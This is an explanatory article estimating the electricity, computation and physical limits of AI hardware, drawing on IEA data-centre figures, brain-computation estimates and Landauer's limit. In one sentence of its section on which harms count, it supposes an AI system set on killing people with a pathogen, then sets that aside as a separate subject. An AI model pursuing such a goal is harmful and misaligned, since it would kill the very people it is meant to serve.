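# Could AI's hardware and energy needs damage the biosphere? How to estimate the physical limits

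## The question and the quantities that answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers, which use electricity, turn it into heat and take up land. Making them takes metals, water and fuel. Most of them sit in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with their own cooling equipment and backup power. If their number kept growing, these computers might damage the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth and the conditions in the air, water and soil that keep them alive.

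Some writers say AI would keep expanding until it overheated the Earth or covered it with machines and power plants. Others say AI could never get enough energy to become so capable or so large. Both claims are about quantities, so anyone can check them with multiplication and division, provided the inputs are right to within a factor of about ten. Many possible outcomes lie between these two. For example, physics might permit an enormous fleet of AI computers that nobody could build quickly, or that nobody would pay for.

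### Which harms count

The harm at issue is an unintended side effect of building and running the machines, like the harm to fish when a power station's cooling water warms a river. Intended harm is a separate subject. An AI system set on killing people with a pathogen would need very little electricity to do it, so an estimate in terawatts doesn't help us judge how likely such an attack is. The estimate also doesn't depend on who decides to build the computers, since a terawatt of them gives off the same heat whether a company, a government or an AI system makes that decision.

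Side effects also differ in how far they reach. The International Energy Agency (IEA) has written that data centres use a small share of the world's electricity but have far more pronounced local effects. Water use is a typical local complaint. In February 2026, communities in Johor, a Malaysian state with one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, protested against the amount of water these sites use (Eco-Business, *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*).

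Regional harm affects a whole electricity system or river basin. Data centres accounted for half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025 but only a small part of the growth worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids can support at their peak, according to Asianet Newsable's account of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the agency's main annual forecast.

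Planetary harm comes through what all places share, chiefly atmospheric carbon dioxide and the Earth's heat balance. So far, data centres contribute little. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes a year in 2035, which would be about 2 percent of the electricity sector's emissions. Data centres can still worsen a town's water shortage, but such local harm is weak evidence about the fate of the biosphere, which depends on how the planetary effects grow if the fleet of data centres becomes tens or thousands of times larger.

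### Power, energy and capacity

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and a terawatt (TW) is a trillion. Electricity statistics usually give energy per year in terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is the energy that a terawatt delivers in an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing TWh per year by 8,760 gives the average power in terawatts. According to the IEA, the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 0.055 TW, or 55 GW.

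Power and energy use lead to different harms. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as waste heat, so the rate at which they produce heat depends on how much power they draw, and they stop producing it when they are turned off. Carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels builds up in the air, so its effect depends on the total energy generated over time. A coal plant that runs for thirty years emits roughly thirty times as much carbon dioxide as a similar plant that runs for one, and much of it stays in the air long after the plant has closed.

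Capacity is the most power that a plant or data centre can supply or draw, and is always higher than average power. Companies mostly announce capacities. According to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, a conventional data centre has a capacity of 10 to 25 megawatts (millions of watts), while a large AI-focused one can reach 100 megawatts or more and use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. The data file that accompanies the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) lists capacity and consumption separately, along with the load factor, which is average power as a share of capacity.

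As a working figure, data centres' average power draw is about half their capacity. The world's data centres had a total capacity of about 120 GW in 2026, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian account of the agency's November outlook. The average draw in 2025 was 55 GW, which gives a load factor of 46 percent against the 2026 capacity. Because capacity was growing fast, the true ratio for either year is probably somewhat higher. For 2030 the agency projects consumption of about 1,000 TWh, an average of 114 GW on a capacity of about 240 GW, which gives 48 percent. The IEA attributes part of the gap to operators filling their buildings with servers gradually and often asking for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

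Planned capacity is an even looser measure. According to figures in Portfolio, developers worldwide planned about 195 GW of gas-fired plants to supply data centres as of August 2026, nearly all of it in the United States. Earlier that year, the IEA expected 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power to serve data centres by 2030. Multiplying the announced capacity by 8,760, the hours in a year, would overstate the plants' electricity output several times over.

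### From computation to consequences

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for very large and very small values. The total computation needed to train an AI model is measured in FLOP, however long the training lasts. The speed of a running fleet of chips is measured in FLOP per second, and a chip's efficiency in FLOP per joule of energy.

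Dividing the speed by the efficiency gives the power:

power (watts) = computation wanted (FLOP per second) ÷ efficiency (FLOP per joule)

Dividing the computation rate, in FLOP per second, by the hardware's efficiency, in FLOP per joule, gives the power in joules per second, or watts. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP per second on machines that perform 10¹² FLOP per joule requires 10¹² watts, or 1 TW. The later estimates build on this one, so any error in it carries through to them. If the computation needed is actually a hundred times smaller, the power and waste heat are too.

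The efficiency figure has to cover the whole data centre. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers use about 60 percent of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, and cooling uses from about 7 percent at the most efficient large sites to over 30 percent at less efficient ones. If the 10¹² FLOP per joule in the example covered only the servers, the fleet would draw about 1.7 TW.

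Both terms in the division are changing. The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. That alone would have made AI's electricity demand collapse, but the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025. More people were using AI, and some had taken up video generation and agents that carry out long tasks on their own, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. An estimate that assumes more efficient chips but a fixed amount of computation will be too low.

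The second link runs from power and hardware to physical effects, and each effect needs its own conversion figure:

- Carbon depends on the energy used and on how much carbon dioxide the power source emits per kilowatt-hour. A coal plant and a solar farm of equal output differ enormously here.
- Land depends on how many watts a power source yields per square metre, plus the ground under the data centres themselves.
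- Water goes into cooling, both at the data centre and at many power plants, and into making chips.
- Materials depend on how much hardware the fleet contains and how often its owners replace it. Power is only a rough guide to that.
- Heat needs almost no conversion, because nearly every watt the machines draw ends up as a watt of heat. What remains to work out is how much the planet warms in response.

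The last link is growth, which determines when an effect would become harmful. A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles in a fixed time, called its doubling time. Data-centre electricity use grew by 17 percent in 2025, and at that rate it doubles about every four and a half years. An effect that is harmless today may be three doublings away from causing trouble or thirty, and that difference matters to anyone deciding what to do about it.

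Several of the inputs are uncertain by far more than a few percent, so the estimate works in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can still show whether a fleet would noticeably warm the planet if the threshold is a factor of a hundred away. If the threshold is close to the estimate, answering the question requires more precise numbers.

### Starting figures

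Four of the figures in the table below still need a source. World electricity use was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's mid-year update, as reported in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. World primary energy is a wider total that counts the energy in fuels and other sources before it is converted into electricity, motion or heating. The IEA's figure for 2025 was 655 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), or an average of 20.8 TW, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). The Energy Institute, a professional body, publishes a rival count of just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 TW, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. The rounded figure of about 20 TW covers both estimates.

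The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites and infers their potential capacity from the state of construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, with about 50 GW still to come when construction is finished.

The Earth's surface area is about 510 trillion square metres, and each square metre absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight on average, across day and night and all latitudes. The total is about 122,000 TW. The planet reflects the rest of the sunlight that reaches it, and this fraction, called its albedo, is a little under 30 percent.

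| Quantity | Energy per year | Power | Multiple of data-centre use in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW average | 1 | IEA |
| Data centres, 2030 (projection) | about 1,000 TWh | 114 GW average | 2 | Asianet Newsable, from the IEA |
| All data centres, 2026 | | 120 GW capacity | | Portfolio, from the IEA |
| 93 large AI sites, September 2026 | | 17 GW capacity | | Asianet Newsable, from the IEA |
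| World electricity use, 2025 | 28,600 TWh | 3.3 TW average | 59 | Changemakr Asia, from the IEA |
| World primary energy, 2025 | about 182,000 TWh | about 20 TW average | about 370 | Bayern Innovativ, from the IEA |
| Sunlight absorbed by the Earth | about 1.1 billion TWh | about 122,000 TW average | about 2.2 million | Arithmetic above |

The 2030 projection comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies that governments have adopted or formally proposed. It is slightly higher than the 950 TWh the agency projected earlier in 2026. The IEA describes both present and future consumption as substantially uncertain, so even the starting figure is not reliable to three digits.

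### The 1 TW case and the 1,000 TW case

Two hypothetical fleets of AI computers illustrate the chain. The first draws 1 TW on average, which is about 18 times what all data centres used in 2025 and close to a third of the world's present electricity. It is also about a twentieth of world primary energy, though generating it from fuel would take a larger share because power plants lose much of the fuel's energy as heat. At today's load factor, the data centres would need about 2 TW of capacity. The second fleet draws 1,000 TW, about 18,000 times what data centres used in 2025. This is some fifty times all the energy that humanity now uses, but less than 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

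Both figures are yardsticks, not forecasts. In the IEA's highest case for 2035, data centres use a little over 1,700 TWh, an average of about 0.2 TW. In its lowest case, their use levels off at around 700 TWh. The higher case is about two and a half times the lower, but still only a fifth of the smaller yardstick.

If data centres' power use kept growing at its 2025 rate of 17 percent a year, it would reach 1 TW in the mid-2040s and 1,000 TW in the late 2080s. If power use across all data centres grew by 50 percent a year, as it did in AI-focused ones in 2025, the dates would be about 2032 and 2049. These dates are extrapolated from a single year's growth and don't account for whether anyone could make the chips or build the power plants in time.

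The cases deliberately span a factor of a thousand, from an industry that would strain existing electricity systems to one that would use far more energy than people now use for everything. Waste heat is proportional to power, so a 10 TW fleet gives off ten times as much heat as a 1 TW fleet. Carbon emissions don't scale that way, because a much larger fleet would probably run on a different mix of power sources.

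## Step 1: How much computation a capable AI could need

The power formula starts from the amount of computation needed, which can mean three different quantities. Training an AI system takes a total number of FLOP. Running one copy of it takes a number of FLOP per second, and running many copies takes that rate multiplied by the number of copies. Arguments about AI and energy often go wrong by using a figure for one of these quantities to draw a conclusion about another.

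### Training, running and copying

During training, software adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its output is good enough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing resources behind AI, puts the largest training run of known size at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. It estimates that the run took 246 million hours of work by H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip that draws at most 700 watts. To estimate the energy used, Epoch AI roughly doubled the 700 watts to account for networking and other equipment, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and multiplied by three-quarters because chips seldom draw their maximum. The total is 310 GWh, which a 1 TW fleet would use in 19 minutes. This estimate rests on vague public statements by xAI.

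OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each chip and its share of the building drew 2 kW, a plausible round number, the run needed about 0.2 GW. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that the next step is 400,000 chips. If current trends continue, a frontier run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). That is a lot of power for one project, but it is 1 percent of the 1 TW case.

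Companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. Even so, all of OpenAI's operations at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving around a billion users, ran on no more than 1.9 GW of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of OpenAI's computation that year went to research and training.

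Training a system of a given ability is a finite job. It also has a practical time limit, because a run that takes too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI's estimate of the longest sensible run is based on this trade-off. Developers can always train a bigger model next, and the computation used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But training a model that matches an older one soon takes only a small share of the available computing capacity. According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, by December 2025 the largest data centre could have trained more than 20 models a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship.

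The computation needed to run one copy depends on the model's size and speed. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. People think at around 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. At that pace, a copy of GPT-5 needs about 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second. On software tasks, it processes more text than a person would, using 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a human an hour. Matching a human programmer's speed would therefore take up to about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

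No such limit applies to the number of copies. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has the file and suitable chips can start another copy. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. Dividing by the tokens a person thinks through in a working day gives about 80 million "digital workers", and dividing by the tokens GPT-5 uses for a day's worth of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate counts only tasks that the models can already do. Doubling the speed of every copy raises total output as much as doubling the number of copies. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario exercise from 2025, a leading company at the end of 2027 uses 6 percent of its computing resources to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking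 speed.

If AI used a terawatt of power, most of it would therefore go to running copies of trained models, some of which would be running experiments for the next model. The number of copies depends on chips, electricity and how much people will pay for the output.

### Estimates from the human brain

Nobody can measure how much computation a system that doesn't exist yet will need, so estimates for future AI usually start from the human brain. Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP) per second would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do. His report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used four methods and drew on consultations with more than 30 experts.

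Carlsmith relied most on counting signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each crossing, which covers simple models of what a signal does plus two orders of magnitude for complications. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also allowed 100 to a million FLOP per second for computing whether each neuron fires, which gives the same range for 10¹¹ neurons. He didn't expect learning or the brain's slower chemical signals to raise the total much, though he was least sure about learning.

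A second method starts with the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. An image-recognition network that handles ten pictures a second needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith guessed what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much better the brain does it than the network, and estimated 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. He called the guesses "very made-up". Models of the retina, scaled up the same way, gave estimates as high as 10²⁰.

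The other two methods served as rough checks. Landauer's limit is the least energy that must become heat when a computer erases one bit. It implies that an ideal conventional computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. This isn't a strict upper bound for the brain, which may not compute that way. Carlsmith also mentioned estimates based on how fast brains and computers move information, though he hadn't vetted them. Most fall between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

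He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, so the requirement is still very uncertain.

Neuroscientists disagree partly because some start with a simple model of the neuron and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start with the cell's full chemistry and ask for evidence that some of it can be left out. Experiments can't yet settle the disagreement. Researchers had mapped the nematode worm's 302 neurons by 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Scaling up one detailed model of a single neuron gives an estimate of 10²¹ FLOP per second for a brain. Noise and redundancy among neurons suggest a lower number. Carlsmith found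 the arguments for lower estimates stronger, but acknowledged that the experts he reached may have tended to favor them.

Carlsmith's figures also estimate how much computation would be enough, and the minimum could be far lower. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a crossing, though a better engineer might need only a tenth of them.

A "brain equivalent" below means a computing speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A machine that reaches this speed does not necessarily think as well as a person. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at this speed a human's learning up to age thirty corresponds to about 10²⁴ FLOP. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) gives a range of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP for the same period. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as the 10²⁴ FLOP estimate.

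### The argument that energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reached a very different result from the same organ. They argue that a machine far more intelligent than people would need more power than any country has, so long as it runs on present kinds of chips. The argument has five premises:

1. A machine can match a brain only by performing computation of the same complexity at the same rate. Clever programming is no way round this.
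2. Detailed brain simulations show what that computation costs on chips. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated 10 million neurons of mouse cortex using 270 kilowatts. Scaled up by the number of neurons, a human brain would take 2.7 GW, where a real one uses 12 watts.
3. The simulation took more than eight hours to cover one second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times too slowly. Running at the speed of life would take 30,000 times the power.
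4. A superintelligence has to outdo humanity's collective intelligence, meaning 8 billion brains.
5. It has to outdo them by a factor of at least three, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

From the second and third premises, Stiefel and Coggan conclude that the brain is 2.7 × 10¹³ times as energy-efficient as computer hardware. Multiplying everything together gives their "Erasi equation":

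12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

That is over 60 million times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. For a machine that only has to beat a single person, the estimate is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W (970 TW), so one such machine would use almost all the power in the 1,000 TW case. The United States had 1.2 TW of generating capacity at the time. An earlier draft, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, claimed that energy use "will prevent" superintelligence. The published article calls superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future and says new kinds of hardware could change that.

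The article divides 2.7 GW by 12 watts and gets 9 × 10⁸, but the correct answer is about 2 × 10⁸, so both results are about four times too high. This error hardly matters with margins this large, and the premises matter much more.

The Blue Brain simulation's figures imply about 4 × 10²³ FLOP per second for a human brain running at normal speed. This is 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate and 400 times the level he thought a machine was very unlikely to need. The simulation included so much detail because its purpose was to study biology. Stiefel and Coggan still regard the figure as an underestimate, since the simulation left out many of the cell's processes. They accept that a machine could imitate a brain's function without copying its anatomy, but expect this to reduce the computation needed by a factor of a thousand at most.

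The hardware was also inefficient. It performed about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule, while the best AI chips are now rated at up to 10¹³. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, the same real-time simulation would use about 0.4 TW instead of tens of terawatts. The reduction could be smaller in practice, because brain simulations may need more precise arithmetic and more memory than AI models do.

The estimate is much lower if we keep the last two premises, harsh as they are, but use Carlsmith's central figure for a brain (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) and the efficiency of current chips (10¹² to 10¹³ FLOP per joule). Three times 8 billion brains then require 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP per second, which takes 2.4 to 24 TW. The upper figure is slightly more than all the primary energy people now use, so a machine on that scale would be an enormous undertaking. But it is more than eleven orders of magnitude below the previous estimate.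 Between eight and nine of those come from dropping the assumption that a thinking machine must simulate a brain in detail, and most of the rest come from more efficient chips.

It is also doubtful that a capable AI would need to outthink all of humanity combined. Most of the 8 billion human brains spend their time on seeing, walking, eating and talking, and many do the same work. An AI could outperform every specialist in a field without matching humanity's total mental activity.

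### Does a machine have to simulate a brain?

Stiefel and Coggan wrote that highly simplified neurons and synapses "will certainly not suffice". Today's AI models are built almost entirely from such parts, and the results since 2023 are strong evidence against the claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model also helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, and OpenAI says it can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most of the mental work that people do. Axios cautions that it is not yet clear how well Astra handles such tasks in the real world without critical errors.

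The premise fails as a general rule about intelligence, although its defenders can reply that the 2023 article excluded success in limited domains from the start. Those domains now include a good part of highly paid professional work, which AI systems do with a tiny fraction of what the Erasi equation implies they need. Some other abilities may well need much more computation than mathematics does. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, from February 2026, still describes the flexible thinking at which humans excel as something language models don't even attempt, and points to the trouble engineers had with self-driving cars.

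Suppose the sceptics are right about the remaining abilities, and a complete mind needs 10²¹ FLOP per second. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, it would draw 1 GW, about half of what OpenAI's fleet used at the end of 2025. A company could afford to run one such mind, but hardly a billion.

A dispute over Cannell's essay concerned the same point. Cannell argued that the brain is already close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, so an AI would have little room to redesign itself to be far more efficient. A commenter replied that a superintelligence could be a brain the size of a factory. Human skulls and diets limit human brains to about 20 watts, but a building next to a power station has no such limit. Cannell granted that energy isn't a tight constraint on early human-level AI, but expected it to become a larger share of the cost. Inefficiency makes each mind more expensive, which matters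 most when someone wants a very large number of them.

### The 1 TW case in brain equivalents

At 10¹² to 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a 1 TW fleet performs 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the equivalent of 1 to 10 billion brains. Each draws 100 to 1,000 watts, compared with 12 to 20 for the real thing. The count changes in proportion to the computation assumed per brain:

| FLOP per second assumed per brain | Brains in the 1 TW case at 10¹² FLOP per joule | Brains at 10¹³ FLOP per joule |
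|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁵ (central figure) | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of the range) | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10²¹ (Carlsmith: under 10 percent likely to need more) | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Both efficiencies are somewhat higher than working systems achieve. Grok 4's training performed about 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule of electricity, and at that rate the fleet would amount to 450 million brain equivalents. Chips that serve users are less efficient, running at perhaps 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed.

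Using the central figure, computers with the raw speed of 8 billion human brains would need 0.8 to 8 TW, or roughly 4 to 40 percent of the world's primary energy. Energy is no obstacle to building one very capable system, or even a million. The 1,000 TW case would provide 1 to 10 trillion brain equivalents, more than a hundred for every person alive, and it is unclear what that much computation would be used for.

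The count doesn't show that anyone could write software to make those machines think. The world already has AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Each H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about one brain equivalent, but together they can't replace 20 million skilled people. Thinking also takes memory and fast connections to it. Carlsmith left both out of his estimate, though he noted that they are often the bottleneck.

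Counting brain equivalents can also underestimate how much work AI can do. When Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 7 million digital workers, OpenAI's computers performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for only about 100,000 brain equivalents. Epoch describes the gap as 500-fold, but its figures give 70-fold. The gap shrinks to about 20-fold after adjusting for hours, because a digital worker's day is eight hours and a brain equivalent's is 24. On the tasks GPT-5 could do at all, it needed far less computation than the brain-based figure suggests.

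### How better software changes the requirement

Software improvements let a system reach the same ability with less computation. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that training could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. It starts from a projection that "GPT-6" would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. Human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so matching human efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude if each computation is equally useful in both. The paper adds four to ten more because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to fit the brain into a skull. The total is 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle.

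Forethought calls this a rough research note and has low confidence in the method. The starting point of 10²⁹ FLOP looks too high. A hundred thousand chips that each deliver 10¹⁵ FLOP per second perform a little under 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days, so the real GPT-6 probably used about a hundredth of the projected amount. From that lower figure, the remaining room for reduction is closer to 10 orders of magnitude. The estimate is also strange if taken literally, because cutting 10²⁹ FLOP by 12 orders of magnitude leaves 10¹⁷, which a single H100 running at its rated speed performs in under two minutes. Large gains from software are likely, but the full 12 orders of magnitude are not a sound basis for planning.

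If software for running models became a hundred times more efficient, a fleet that draws 1 TW could do the same work with 10 GW. So far, though, the amount of work has grown, as the rise in AI's electricity use shows. OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, but the company's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

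## Step 2: How much energy the computation must take

A fleet of AI computers could use a thousandth of the electricity if its chips became a thousand times more energy-efficient and its workload stayed the same. So far the workload has always changed, and chips built from today's transistors probably can't improve that much, although physics allows it.

### What a leading chip does with a joule

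Rubin, NVIDIA's newest AI chip, was ramping up to full production in 2026. NVIDIA rates it at 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers. AgentWiki, a third-party reference site, lists its maximum power as about 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the operating mode. These figures give 7.6 × 10¹² to 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for the chip alone.

An efficiency figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits that represent each number. Multiplying shorter numbers takes fewer transistors, and AI models tolerate the rounding. NVIDIA also gives totals for a whole 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips:

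| Precision | One chip, FLOP per second | Whole site, FLOP per second | Whole site, FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10¹² |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

The site has 2.5 kilowatts for each chip. If the chip uses 1.8, that leaves 0.7 kilowatts, or 28 percent, for cooling, networking, ordinary processors and power conversion, which is a smaller share than most real data centres use for these.

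These are also a vendor's peak figures, and chips spend much of their time waiting for data or work. Epoch AI's estimate for the training of Grok 4 implies that the chips averaged a little under 60 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, and chips that serve users reach perhaps 5 to 30 percent. At those rates, a Rubin site would deliver about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in training and 0.35 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹² in serving users. The true values are somewhat higher because a waiting chip draws less power than a busy one. For a fleet in daily use, 10¹² FLOP per joule is a reasonable round figure and 10¹³ is optimistic.

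### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum price in heat. Suppose a memory cell stores one bit as a particle in a box, which sits on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the particle on the left wherever it was before. The minimum heat follows in four steps:

1. Before the erasure, the particle could be in either of two states. Physicists measure this uncertainty as entropy, S = k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. For one unknown bit, S = k ln 2.
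2. After the erasure only one state is possible, and S = k ln 1 = 0. The cell has lost k ln 2 of entropy.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore Q is at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

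No design can avoid this, because the basic laws of physics are reversible. As *Back to the Future* (2018) explains, complete knowledge of a closed system now would be enough to work out its past, so information can't vanish. When a computer erases a bit, the information goes into the random motion of atoms, which is heat. Physicists have confirmed the principle in experiments cited by *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), including one on a single atom.

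Cooling a computer lowers Landauer's limit but not the minimum total energy, because refrigeration uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. Physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimate that a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor can work as a memory bit at about five times Landauer's limit at 4.2 kelvin. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, the estimate relies on simulations, and one of the paper's three reviewers recommended against publishing it. The estimate also leaves out refrigeration. The limit is 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvin than at 300, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to a room at 300. The room therefore still receives at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, where T is the room's temperature.

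### From erased bits to arithmetic

Forethought converts the limit into FLOP per joule, starting from a rounded figure of 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate results, for a total of about 10 erasures per operation. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ by 10 gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. That is 3 million times the 10¹³ Forethought assumes for today's chips, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude more.

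The figure for today is reasonable for a chip's rated speed at 8 bits. The gap is 7.5 orders of magnitude if measured from the 10¹² of a working fleet. That is ten times larger than the gap from the rated figure, but keeping chips busier would close part of the difference.

Ten erasures per operation is much harder to defend for ordinary circuits, which discard information at nearly every gate. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, describe a lean 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. About 30 of its roughly 300 transistors switch in a typical operation. The circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit version would switch about 120. If each switch involves one erasure, 10 is too low and the ceiling drops by a factor of about ten. Getting down to 10 erasures would take circuits that avoid erasing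 their intermediate results, but such circuits could also keep their inputs and erase fewer than 10, so 10 isn't a strict minimum for them.

Landauer's limit also underestimates the energy needed per erasure. To hold a bit, a device needs an energy barrier between its two states, and random thermal motion crosses a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. For a barrier of kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so the memory would be useless. Reliable storage needs 10 to 100 times as much energy, according to Ho and colleagues. Erasing a bit faster also takes more energy, since a device reaches Landauer's limit only if it erases infinitely slowly.

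Both corrections together lower the estimate from 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule to between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷, which is still 3.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude above the rated efficiency of today's chips. This assumes that moving data between the transistors takes no energy.

### Why conventional transistors stop much earlier

Nearly all chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, in which a circuit represents a 1 by charging a piece of metal or silicon and a 0 by draining it, which wastes the charge each time. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT added up the energy losses in such chips to estimate how efficient they could become.

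Switching a transistor would use at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and a 4-bit operation needs 30 to 3,000 switching events. The upper end of that count includes the circuitry that controls the arithmetic, which takes up much of a real chip.

Wires use at least as much energy. The energy to charge and drain a wire is its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has stayed at about 2 picofarads since at least 2007, even as transistors shrank. Charging a wire only 100 nanometres long to today's 0.7 volts takes about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, more than 3,000 times Landauer's limit. Moving data farther takes much more energy. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 500 operations. The estimate counts only the short wires inside the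 arithmetic unit, so it understates the energy needed.

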